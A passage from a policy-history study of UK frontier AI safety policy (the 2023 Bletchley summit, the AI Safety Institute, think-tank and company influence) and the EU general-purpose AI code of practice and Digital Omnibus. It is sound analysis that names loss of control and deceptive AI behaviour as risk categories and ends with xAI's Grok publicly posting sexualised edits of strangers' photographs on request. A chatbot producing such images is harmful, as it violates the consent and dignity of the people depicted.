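Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, soon referred to FLI's letter in a parliamentary debate on data protection and argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems were safe. The letter's British signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the head of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Hogarth, a technology investor. In an article three weeks later, Hogarth wrote that "we are not powerless to slow down this race".

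None of this had changed the government's plans by late April. The taskforce's original job was to secure "sovereign capabilities", meaning British access to powerful models, and to help people adopt reliable ones. When ministers mentioned safety, they meant that products should be safe for customers to use. Because the £100 million was already committed when the taskforce's purpose changed, Sunak could turn towards catastrophic risk without finding new money.

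The meeting on 24 May looks more important. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) describes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic meeting Sunak in the cabinet room. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the three discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat. No think tank had this kind of access. In 2018, however, the Lords committee had already proposed a summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019.

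Six days after the meeting, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three company chiefs signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a British AI pioneer who had just left Google to speak freely. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit the following week, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", although his government had just decided not to regulate AI. He then put Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter in March, in charge of the taskforce.

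The institutes' most detailed contribution, *Frontier AI Regulation*, came after these decisions, in July. Its lead author was Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and his co-authors included Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that the most capable models might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, that these abilities could appear unexpectedly, and that models were hard to control once they had spread. It called for governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report on their models, and have powers to enforce compliance, possibly through licences. Developers would assess the risks before release and let outsiders check their work.

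The proposal appealed to officials who feared burdening business. The computation used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so only a few companies could afford to build them, and a government could regulate those few and leave everybody else alone. Critics argued that such rules would concentrate power in the same few companies and that the security risks were speculative. CLTR briefed officials at No 10, the prime minister's office, on the paper. In August, CLTR and a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute followed it with a framework for British policymakers (Janjeva, Mulani et al., 2023).

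### Effective altruism and the taskforce

The briefing became public in September 2023, when Politico reported on the influence that people connected with effective altruism had gained over Sunak's AI policy. Politico also reported that Whittlestone was on a part-time secondment to the government, and it examined the taskforce's first four partners, three of which were funded by donors in or close to the movement. The four included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities.

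The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, separately investigated individuals and published its findings in Byline Times as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. It reported that David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two expert researchers at the time, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. Paul Christiano, who sat on the advisory board, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, Christiano worked at OpenAI and shared a home with Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. Karnofsky was advising Christiano's Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, when the government chose ARC Evals as a partner. The department responsible for the taskforce did not answer The Citizens' questions about conflicts of interest.

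These ties are closer than most officials would like to see in a drug regulator, but they also reflect how small the field was. In 2023 few people outside the companies knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and effective altruist donors had been funding many of those who did. A taskforce in a hurry would probably have hired some of them whatever the prime minister's advisers believed. The Citizens opposes the whole enterprise, which it suspects of serving a "neoliberal digital future", but some of its evidence is about companies. Matt Clifford, who was vice-chair of the advisory board and Sunak's representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment firm that took money from Hassabis and another DeepMind founder.

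The Frontier AI Taskforce's board was also broader than its critics suggested. Its members included the government's chief scientific adviser for national security and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partners, with expertise in biological weapons, hacking and deceptive behaviour by AI.

The government denied that the movement was steering its policy. CLTR replied that it also worked on near-term risks, which is true. Whittlestone had co-written a paper arguing that the distinction between near-term and long-term risks was unhelpful. Before the summit, she told Time that extreme risks were getting so much attention that she was "almost worrying that that's gone too far". She thought that British policymakers were neglecting inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power, and she had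 encouraged officials to involve AI ethics experts in the summit. But CLTR still works mainly on extreme risk, and Open Philanthropy has given it £4 million over three years for that reason.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who works on existential risk, attributed politicians' new interest to ChatGPT rather than to a change in lobbying. In his view, people like him had been making the same arguments for years, and politicians wanted to hear them in 2023 because they had used ChatGPT. Belfield belongs to the network that Politico was describing, but the timing supports his explanation. The network could still have had influence. In Kingdon's terms, ChatGPT opened a policy window, and officials who suddenly want advice tend to turn to people who have already written about the subject.

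### The Bletchley summit

In the weeks before the summit, Sunak himself lobbied other governments to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. He largely succeeded, as 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". China and the United States both signed, although some Conservative politicians had opposed inviting China.

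In a speech at the Royal Society a week before the meeting, Sunak said that only the companies building frontier models were testing them, and that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework". But he also said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. A testing body fitted both statements because it would give the government its own information without imposing any duty on a company.

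*Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the UK government's background paper for the summit, took a wider view than the publicity did. It discussed bias and job losses as well as weapons and loss of control, and acknowledged that it left out many risks. The summit's declaration also mentions fairness and privacy. The summit itself and its agreements were mostly about frontier AI. Governments and companies would work together on testing new models, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair an international report on the state of the science. In a statement to Parliament, republished by Parallel Parliament, ministers said they had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations in Britain before the summit.

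Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the Institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by her Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Institute's staff would test models for dangerous capabilities and do their own research. They had no legal power to demand access to the models, so they needed the companies' consent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong" but found that the Institute worked as fast as a start-up.

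Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, credited Sunak for the attempt in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, but noted complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus". After the summit, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill thought the prime minister could justifiably point to some successes, but the event would have seemed strange to anyone who didn't believe technology companies ruled the world. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, complained that Sunak had warned the public of dangers that could end their way of life but proposed no binding rules.

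### The institutes and campaigners focused on near-term harm

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data, coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, according to its *Data Policy Digest* (2023). The signatories said that the people most affected by AI, including workers, had no proper place at the summit. They also objected to the emphasis on remote risks when employers were already using software to sack people and banks to refuse loans.

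The complaint about access was justified for unions and small groups, but less so for the institutes. The official guest list included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute as well as CLTR, GovAI and FLI, but the summit gave most of its time to the risks that the last three studied.

*Nature* had made the wider case in a June editorial, arguing that talk of doomsday distracted people from the harms AI was already doing. The philosophical essay *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse an outcome would be, the lower the probability at which people should start to take precautions, as they do with nuclear reactors. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore the risk of extinction because it is hypothetical, but it doesn't settle how many officials should work on it, which was the practical question in Whitehall that autumn.

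Ada put much of its effort into the white paper, and in July 2023 it published *Regulating AI in the UK*, with 18 recommendations. Its researchers had found that regulators covered recruitment, education and policing only in part, so the government's plan to rely on them would leave many people without protection. They wanted regulators to have a legal duty to apply the white paper's principles and much more money to do it. They also wanted ministers to start on rules for general-purpose models at once, and so agreed with GovAI on timing.

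Parliament gave the near-term case some support. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models and found that the government had focused too narrowly on a few high-stakes safety risks. The committee wanted more work on near-term dangers such as cyber-attacks, disinformation and computer-generated child abuse images. But it only partly shared the institutes' view. It was at least as worried that Britain would miss the economic benefits of AI, and it offered little support to campaigners against automated welfare decisions.

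Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had faced a similar question in evidence published by the UK Parliament. She agreed that her part of government had "spent so much of the summer" on the summit, but denied that this had stopped anyone paying attention to other things. She named bias and misinformation among the short-term worries that officials had to keep in balance.

Four days after the Lords report, the government answered more than 400 responses to its white paper. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers kept the plan to rely on existing regulators and gave them more money, as Ada had wanted, but no new legal duty. They went further on the most capable models, saying they expected every country would eventually want "targeted mandatory interventions", though Britain would not introduce any yet. CLTR was also dissatisfied, and its staff warned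 that while ministers waited, "existing harms and risks remain unaddressed while new ones will inevitably emerge". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who had called the white paper "toothless exhortation" the year before, told PoliticsHome that the reply still left gaps.

The consultation did little to advance either group's demands for legislation. But the government now had a well-funded body dedicated to the concerns of CLTR and GovAI, while Ada's concerns still depended on a dozen or more regulators that also had other responsibilities.

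### How much the institutes caused

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) is the closest academic study of Britain's turn to frontier AI safety. Cheung, a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, treats ideas as a cause of policy, alongside interests and institutions. She finds that the release of powerful models in late 2022 and early 2023 created a sense of crisis, that the view of AI as a threat to humanity took hold, and that the government changed its approach in response. She suggests that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a distinct kind of power.

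Cheung's analysis of ideas is well suited to showing what changed in the government's thinking. The white paper presented AI mainly as an opportunity that clumsy rules might spoil, and by the autumn ministers were presenting it as a possible catastrophe. The method is less good at identifying who supplied the ideas, because FLI, the Center for AI Safety and the company chiefs were all describing the same threat within a few weeks of each other. Cheung also has a view of her own. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024) argues that regulators should not sidestep AI's present effects on social life, which it calls "messier and more mundane" than human extinction. Holding that view doesn't make her history wrong, and her account of a crisis fits Belfield's.

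In *Governance fix*, Ulnicane studies the summit alongside two other initiatives on generative AI, one by the G7 group of rich democracies and one by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Both followed ChatGPT's launch, so some British response was likely even if no institute had acted.

Of the four kinds of evidence, presence is the strongest here. CLTR briefed No 10, lent Whittlestone to the government and wrote for officials, and people from its network joined the taskforce. CLTR also lists among its activities a submission on the government's security and foreign policy review in March 2023 and six sets of comments on the Cabinet Office's drafts about long-term risks. Officials plainly knew CLTR and wanted its advice, which is not true of most think tanks.

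The timing is evidence against the institutes having caused the summit. FLI's letter came first, but the government did not take its advice in the white paper it published a week later or the taskforce plan it published a month later. The government's position shifted within two weeks of the company chiefs' visit. *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared a month after Sunak announced the summit, although officials may have seen a draft. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a guide that advises rich people to fund CLTR, credits it with contributing to the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, the 2023 biological security strategy and a longer time horizon in the National Security Risk Assessment. It mentions the summit only to show why Britain matters. Founders Pledge had good reason to credit CLTR with the summit if it could, so the omission also counts against the institutes, though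 the guide was written before the summit took place.

The government's wording matches the institutes' more closely. The taskforce put "Frontier AI" in its name while GovAI and CLTR were promoting the phrase. But officials had already referred to frontier systems when they announced the summit in June, and four large companies set up a Frontier Model Forum in July. Since company employees helped write the institutes' paper, the word alone doesn't show whether the government got it from the institutes or the companies.

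The design of the AI Safety Institute is better evidence of influence. In May 2023 Whittlestone co-wrote *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which GovAI's page *Jess Whittlestone* lists among her main publications. She and her co-authors, many of them from DeepMind, wanted developers to test models for dangerous abilities and for a tendency to use them harmfully. The taskforce later said its mission was to build a team that could "evaluate risks at the frontier of AI". This is a fairly specific idea, and the people who had developed it were advising the government or applying for its jobs. The shock of ChatGPT can't explain why Britain chose a laboratory, because other countries were just as startled and the EU responded with rules.

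*Frontier AI Regulation* recommended registration, reporting and enforcement powers as well as testing. The government adopted only the testing and made it voluntary, much as ministers passed over the moratorium in the Ryder Review. The companies could accept this, since they kept control over access to their models and gained a government that took their account of the technology seriously.

If CLTR and GovAI had not existed, Sunak would probably still have held a summit. He was interested in technology, had good contacts in Silicon Valley and wanted an international role for Britain after it left the EU, and three of the most important people in the industry had suggested a summit to him in person. Without the institutes, the taskforce would probably have stayed close to its April purpose, with some safety research added. The institutes and their donors supplied the staff, the partners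 and much of the method for turning alarm about AI into an organisation.

### What lasted

The frontier framing survived a change of government. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which is close to the reasoning of the 2023 paper. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the promise in vaguer words. By mid-2025 ministers had still not introduced a bill. Ritchie and colleagues think one reason may have been fear of losing American investment. Kyle, who had earlier mocked inaction and was by then technology secretary, said ministers needed "a sense of humility" towards companies that outspent the British state on innovation.

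Labour was enthusiastic about AI mainly as a source of growth. The cabinet committed to AI in November 2024, at a meeting where, according to the New Statesman, the science minister introduced Hassabis as the guest. Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak on the existential threat from AI, was now helping Keir Starmer's ministers see its opportunities. The government also asked Clifford, who had organised the Bletchley summit, to write its plan for using AI across the economy.

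Some of the international work continued. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify and manage the risks of their frontier models, and Bengio's panel published a draft of its report. China did not sign the Seoul declaration. At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the declaration, but Britain and the United States refused. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) calls this change of direction a "sharp turn" in British policy.

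On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit ended, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new American administration's hostility to the language of AI safety explains the new name better than anything a British institute did.

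The change removed bias, the near-term institutes' central concern, from the Institute's remit, but added fraud and child abuse images, which are also near-term harms. Research on keeping AI under human control continued, and in July 2025 the Institute launched a £15 million fund for work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

Many of the same people also stayed. Jade Leung was head of research and partnerships at GovAI before joining OpenAI in 2021, and was a lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*. She then became the Institute's chief technology officer. UKTN (2025) reported that Starmer made her his AI adviser in August 2025, to succeed Clifford, and that she divided her time between the Institute and No 10.

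## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2025

Some of the people behind Britain's frontier AI policy later helped to write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, but legislators left the list of those risks to the code. Experts drafted the code between October 2024 and July 2025, and much of the argument was about whether the list should include discrimination.

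The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can follow the code to show that they comply, while other providers have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) explain in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a paper for a Brussels think tank, that Europe's standards bodies could take up to three years to write formal technical standards. Until they finish, the code is the most detailed guide to what Article 55 requires. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

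### The drafters

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the code. It chose them from people who had put themselves forward. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes an opening meeting on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Participants could comment on each draft at online meetings or in writing. The drafters received 354 written replies to the first draft and 336 to the second, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

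The first working group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk. Two of the nine experts in those three groups came from independent institutes that focus on the risks of advanced AI. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of the group on technical safeguards, had founded the KIRA Center, a non-profit in Berlin. He had also been the lead writer of the international AI safety report that Yoshua Bengio chaired after the Bletchley summit.

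Bengio chaired the technical group. He is a university professor, but he had signed FLI's pause letter, and in June 2025, when the code was nearly finished, he launched LawZero, a non-profit whose donors include FLI, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Two other vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, had worked on Britain's AI Safety Institute.

None of the 13 came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now or AlgorithmWatch. Some of them did care about present harms. Marta Ziosi, an Oxford researcher and vice-chair of the group on identifying risks, had published work on bias in a predictive policing tool. Marietje Schaake, a former MEP who chaired the governance group, had written a book on the power of technology companies. But far more of the 13 had spent years thinking about catastrophic risk than about discrimination.

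### The list of risks, draft by draft

| Version | Risks that companies had to assess | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of human oversight; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory |
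| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must consider it but may conclude that it isn't systemic |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) gave discrimination the same status as biological weapons. It defined discrimination as "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". It left open what to do about child abuse images and sexual images made without consent, and asked participants for advice.

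The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, required companies to treat five "selected" risks as systemic. They only had to consider the others, which included privacy infringements, surveillance and abusive images. Fundamental rights were therefore already getting lower priority, although discrimination remained one of the five selected risks.

The drafters also published the criteria behind their choice. They looked for risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and for harm that could spread fast, would be hard to reverse or could be caused by a small group of people. They considered whether international reports recognised the risk and whether a model's developer could test for it. Discrimination easily met these last two criteria, since researchers had been measuring bias for years, but it fitted the others badly because it usually builds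 up through thousands of ordinary decisions and weaker models discriminate too. The AI Office added a note that "systemic risk" needed a uniform interpretation for all companies, and that the list might end up in its own guidelines instead.

In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination to the optional list. A company had to consider an optional risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable, and assess it fully only if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The drafters agreed that these risks were serious, but thought they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as data protection law and the EU's rules for large online platforms.

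This was a reasonable reading of the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Companies can unfairly reject women's job applications without using a frontier model, and other articles of the Act already cover recruitment software. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is a new problem that only a few developers can address.

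### The objections

The most detailed reply was *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation. CDT pointed out that the same definition also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and that Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, names harmful bias and discrimination. Legislators had already limited these duties to highly capable models, and CDT thought the drafters were adding a second test by also asking whether each risk came from that capability.

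CDT then reviewed the other laws. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply only to some finished products. A firm that builds recruitment software on another company's model must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design, which may not include bias in the model. The platform rules require companies to assess risks to rights only if their service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators have to decide which ones case by case.

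CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that finding holds, some discrimination grows with capability, which weakens the drafters' main reason for leaving discrimination out. But the research covers only one kind of prejudice and doesn't establish that advanced models discriminate more in general.

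On 25 March 2025 Brando Benifei, who had co-led the Parliament's work on the Act, and other current and former MEPs also objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. Meyer (2025) published the letter in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The signatories called the new reading "dangerous, undemocratic" and said that the negotiators had never intended it. They feared that a company with extreme political views could distort European elections. Benifei met AI Office staff the same day and came away expecting them to reverse the changes. Schaake promised to keep talking to everyone while the drafters finished the code. Legislators' later statements about their intentions aren't binding, but the drafters couldn't easily dismiss Benifei because he had negotiated the Act.

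Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, wanted protection against deepfakes, propaganda and the inaccurate information that language models produce in bulk. It had walked out by the end of April. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a member of three of the working groups, stayed but complained in published comments that the drafts were moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". One campaigner who stayed said that taking part let the Commission rubber-stamp the result, but that leaving might lower the minimum standards further.

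### Companies' access to the drafters

The main evidence about access is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation with LobbyControl based on interviews and leaked lobbying papers. Companies that develop large models attended special workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations were limited to crowded online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. Participants could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or type comments.

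Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression organisation, said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. The European Commission had promised to send every participant the minutes of the company workshops, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the minutes never came.

The Commission justified the workshops on the grounds that the code would apply to these companies. This was partly fair, because drafters need to know whether a test is practical. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers, which was true of the attendance list, but those participants had much less time with the drafters. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society at all.

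The leaked papers are the strongest evidence that access mattered. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become optional. The phrase comes from the second draft, so they were responding to that text, and the drafters made it optional in the next version.

### The final text

The code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), four "specified systemic risks" are compulsory for every company that signs the chapter:

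- **Weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model helps someone carry out large, sophisticated cyber-attacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

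For all other risks, a company has to list those that might be systemic, using five broad types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. The drafters' examples include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and child abuse images. The company then decides whether each risk is systemic based on its characteristics.

If a company finds that its new model marks down job applications from women, it has to put discrimination on its list of possible systemic risks. But a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so if the company's older and much weaker model marks women down just as often, it can argue that the discrimination doesn't qualify. It would then have no further duty under the chapter to deal with the problem. The company couldn't exclude biological weapons in this way. Even if it thought the danger was small, it would have to work out how an attack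 might happen, estimate the risk and decide whether that risk was acceptable.

Torchio and Goodgeri welcomed the final code because it no longer ranks systemic risks. Their assessment seems too generous, since companies must still assess four risks and use their own judgement about the rest. But the final text is better for rights groups than the March draft. Companies must consider discrimination and document how they identified their risks, so the AI Office can challenge a weak argument.

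Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-led the Parliament's working group on the Act, welcomed the final code, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute was among the critics. Torchio and Goodgeri, who thanked staff of FLI and Pour Demain for help with their paper, called the code an acceptable compromise. They regretted that the drafters had dropped whistleblower protections and that regulators would receive full risk reports only when a company released its model.

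### Whose list it was

The wording of the Act explains most of the list. Recital 110 mentions weapons, cyber-attacks, problems of control and disinformation, so any competent drafters would probably have included something like the final four risks. But it also mentions bias and privacy, so it can't explain why those became less important.

The four risks fit the concerns of GovAI and CLTR very well. But OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023 had covered almost the same four, so the match doesn't show whether the drafters were following the institutes or the companies. The same experts who made discrimination a compulsory risk category in November made it optional in March. Anderljung, the drafter with the clearest link to an institute, wasn't in the group responsible for identifying risks, although the three safety groups worked closely together.

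The institutes had more effect on how the drafters thought about the law's purpose. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies and urged the Commission to enforce it only against risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". *Frontier AI Regulation* had also proposed strict rules for only a few developers. The Act's definition also supported a narrow scope, so the drafters could have reached this view without GovAI, but several of them already held it.

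Company lobbying is the best explanation for the change in March, because the request was specific and the drafters granted it in the next version. But the drafters had published their criterion about advanced capabilities in December, before Google and Microsoft objected to the second draft, and may simply have applied it more strictly. Pressure from the American government on the Commission to weaken its rules may also have contributed. The companies had resisted outside evaluation of their models, but the final code still requires it, except for models that are about as safe as ones already assessed.

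The MEPs and rights groups probably did the most to bring about the partial return of fundamental rights in July. It followed their protests and answered their main complaint, and nobody else with much influence was asking for it. Having a drafter was useful to the institutes focused on catastrophic risk mainly because the risks they cared about were never in much danger of being dropped. An institute focused on discrimination would have had a greater need for a drafter. Two or three such drafters might have changed the outcome in March, but the Act's definition would still have been an obstacle.

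### Enforcement in 2026

The AI Office gave signatories a year's grace from August 2025, and the Act let the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026. Before then, the Commission mainly discussed the code with the companies in the Signatory Taskforce. At the taskforce's third meeting, in spring 2026, members discussed how to forecast when models will become more dangerous and how to identify harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks, so the list was already affecting how officials and companies spent their time.

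Outside organisations have also helped interpret the code. METR (2025), which was called ARC Evals when it worked with the British taskforce, published a model safety framework that companies can copy. It draws mainly on the code's safety chapter, but METR wrote it for a developer worried about "potential catastrophic risks". A company that starts from this template will probably give discrimination less attention than the code allows for.

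Enforcement also depends on staff. In 2025 the chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. Torchio and Goodgeri compared the Office unfavourably with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees but did not enforce any law. They expect the next review of the code by 2027, and want the AI Office to use it to strengthen the code's coverage of discrimination.

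## The EU's Digital Omnibus, 2025 to 2026: delayed duties and a new ban

When the drafters of the code of practice made discrimination an optional risk, they said other parts of the AI Act would deal with it better. The most relevant parts were the duties on high-risk systems such as recruitment software, which companies were due to start following on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, proposed to postpone these duties.

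The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a single law that amends several others, as a simplification. The version that came into force on 27 July 2026 also included a ban the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

### The argument over delay

The final law gives companies 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, to comply with the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit, education and policing. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the deadline moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

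Companies were supposed to meet the high-risk rules by following technical standards that Europe's standards bodies had not finished writing. Without standards, a firm selling recruitment software would have had to guess how much testing for bias was enough. Many governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. Legislators cited both problems as reasons for the delay in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

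In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who co-led the Parliament's work on the Omnibus, said that Europe should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

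The argument about standards is good, but the Commission, the standards bodies and national governments had missed the deadlines themselves. The delay made job applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants wait longer for protection, although they were not responsible for the missed deadlines.

Rights groups had started to object before the proposal appeared. That November, more than 120 civil society organisations and trade unions signed an open letter calling the Commission's plans, which also covered data protection law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. In spring 2026, 35 organisations and researchers pointed out that the AI Office had still not set up the Advisory Forum, the Act's only formal channel for civil society, seven months after applications closed. They said debate on the Omnibus had taken place in "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry.

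Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, warned that the delay would combine with an older exemption to create a loophole. The exemption covers systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, unless the company significantly changes their design. A company that sells the first copy of a CV-ranking program in November 2027, for example, can still sell identical copies in 2030 without meeting the rules. Most software changes constantly, so the exemption's reach will depend largely on which changes regulators count as significant.

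The objectors saved some safeguards. Under the original Act, a company can decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, but must register that decision in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration. Rights groups and the EU's data protection authorities objected that companies could then exempt themselves without anybody knowing. Legislators kept the register but asked companies for less information. They also weakened, but kept, companies' duty to train their staff in AI, and let companies use sensitive personal data to look for bias only when "strictly necessary".

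The campaign had almost no effect on the dates. In March the Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Greens had called the Omnibus deregulation in disguise, but in their statement that day they criticised exemptions for products and didn't mention the new dates.

Disagreement over those exemptions nearly stopped the law from passing. In spring 2026 the trilogue ended without a deal, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The centre-right in the Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted makers of machinery and medical devices to follow the laws for their own products instead of the AI Act. The centre-left and several governments refused. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI, but the day before, his Social Democrat coalition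 partners had urged their MEPs to resist him.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, less than three months before the original duties would have applied. They moved machinery to its own law, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law by August 2028. Medical devices stayed under the AI Act, though the Commission can lift particular duties where another law protects people equally well. The Parliament approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban*. In March, only 23 MEPs had abstained.

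### Grok and the research counts

Elon Musk's company xAI had signed the safety chapter of the code of practice, so it had promised to consider the risk of sexual images made without consent. In late December 2025 xAI added a picture-editing tool to Grok, its chatbot built into the social network X. Users began replying to strangers' photographs with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the results publicly.

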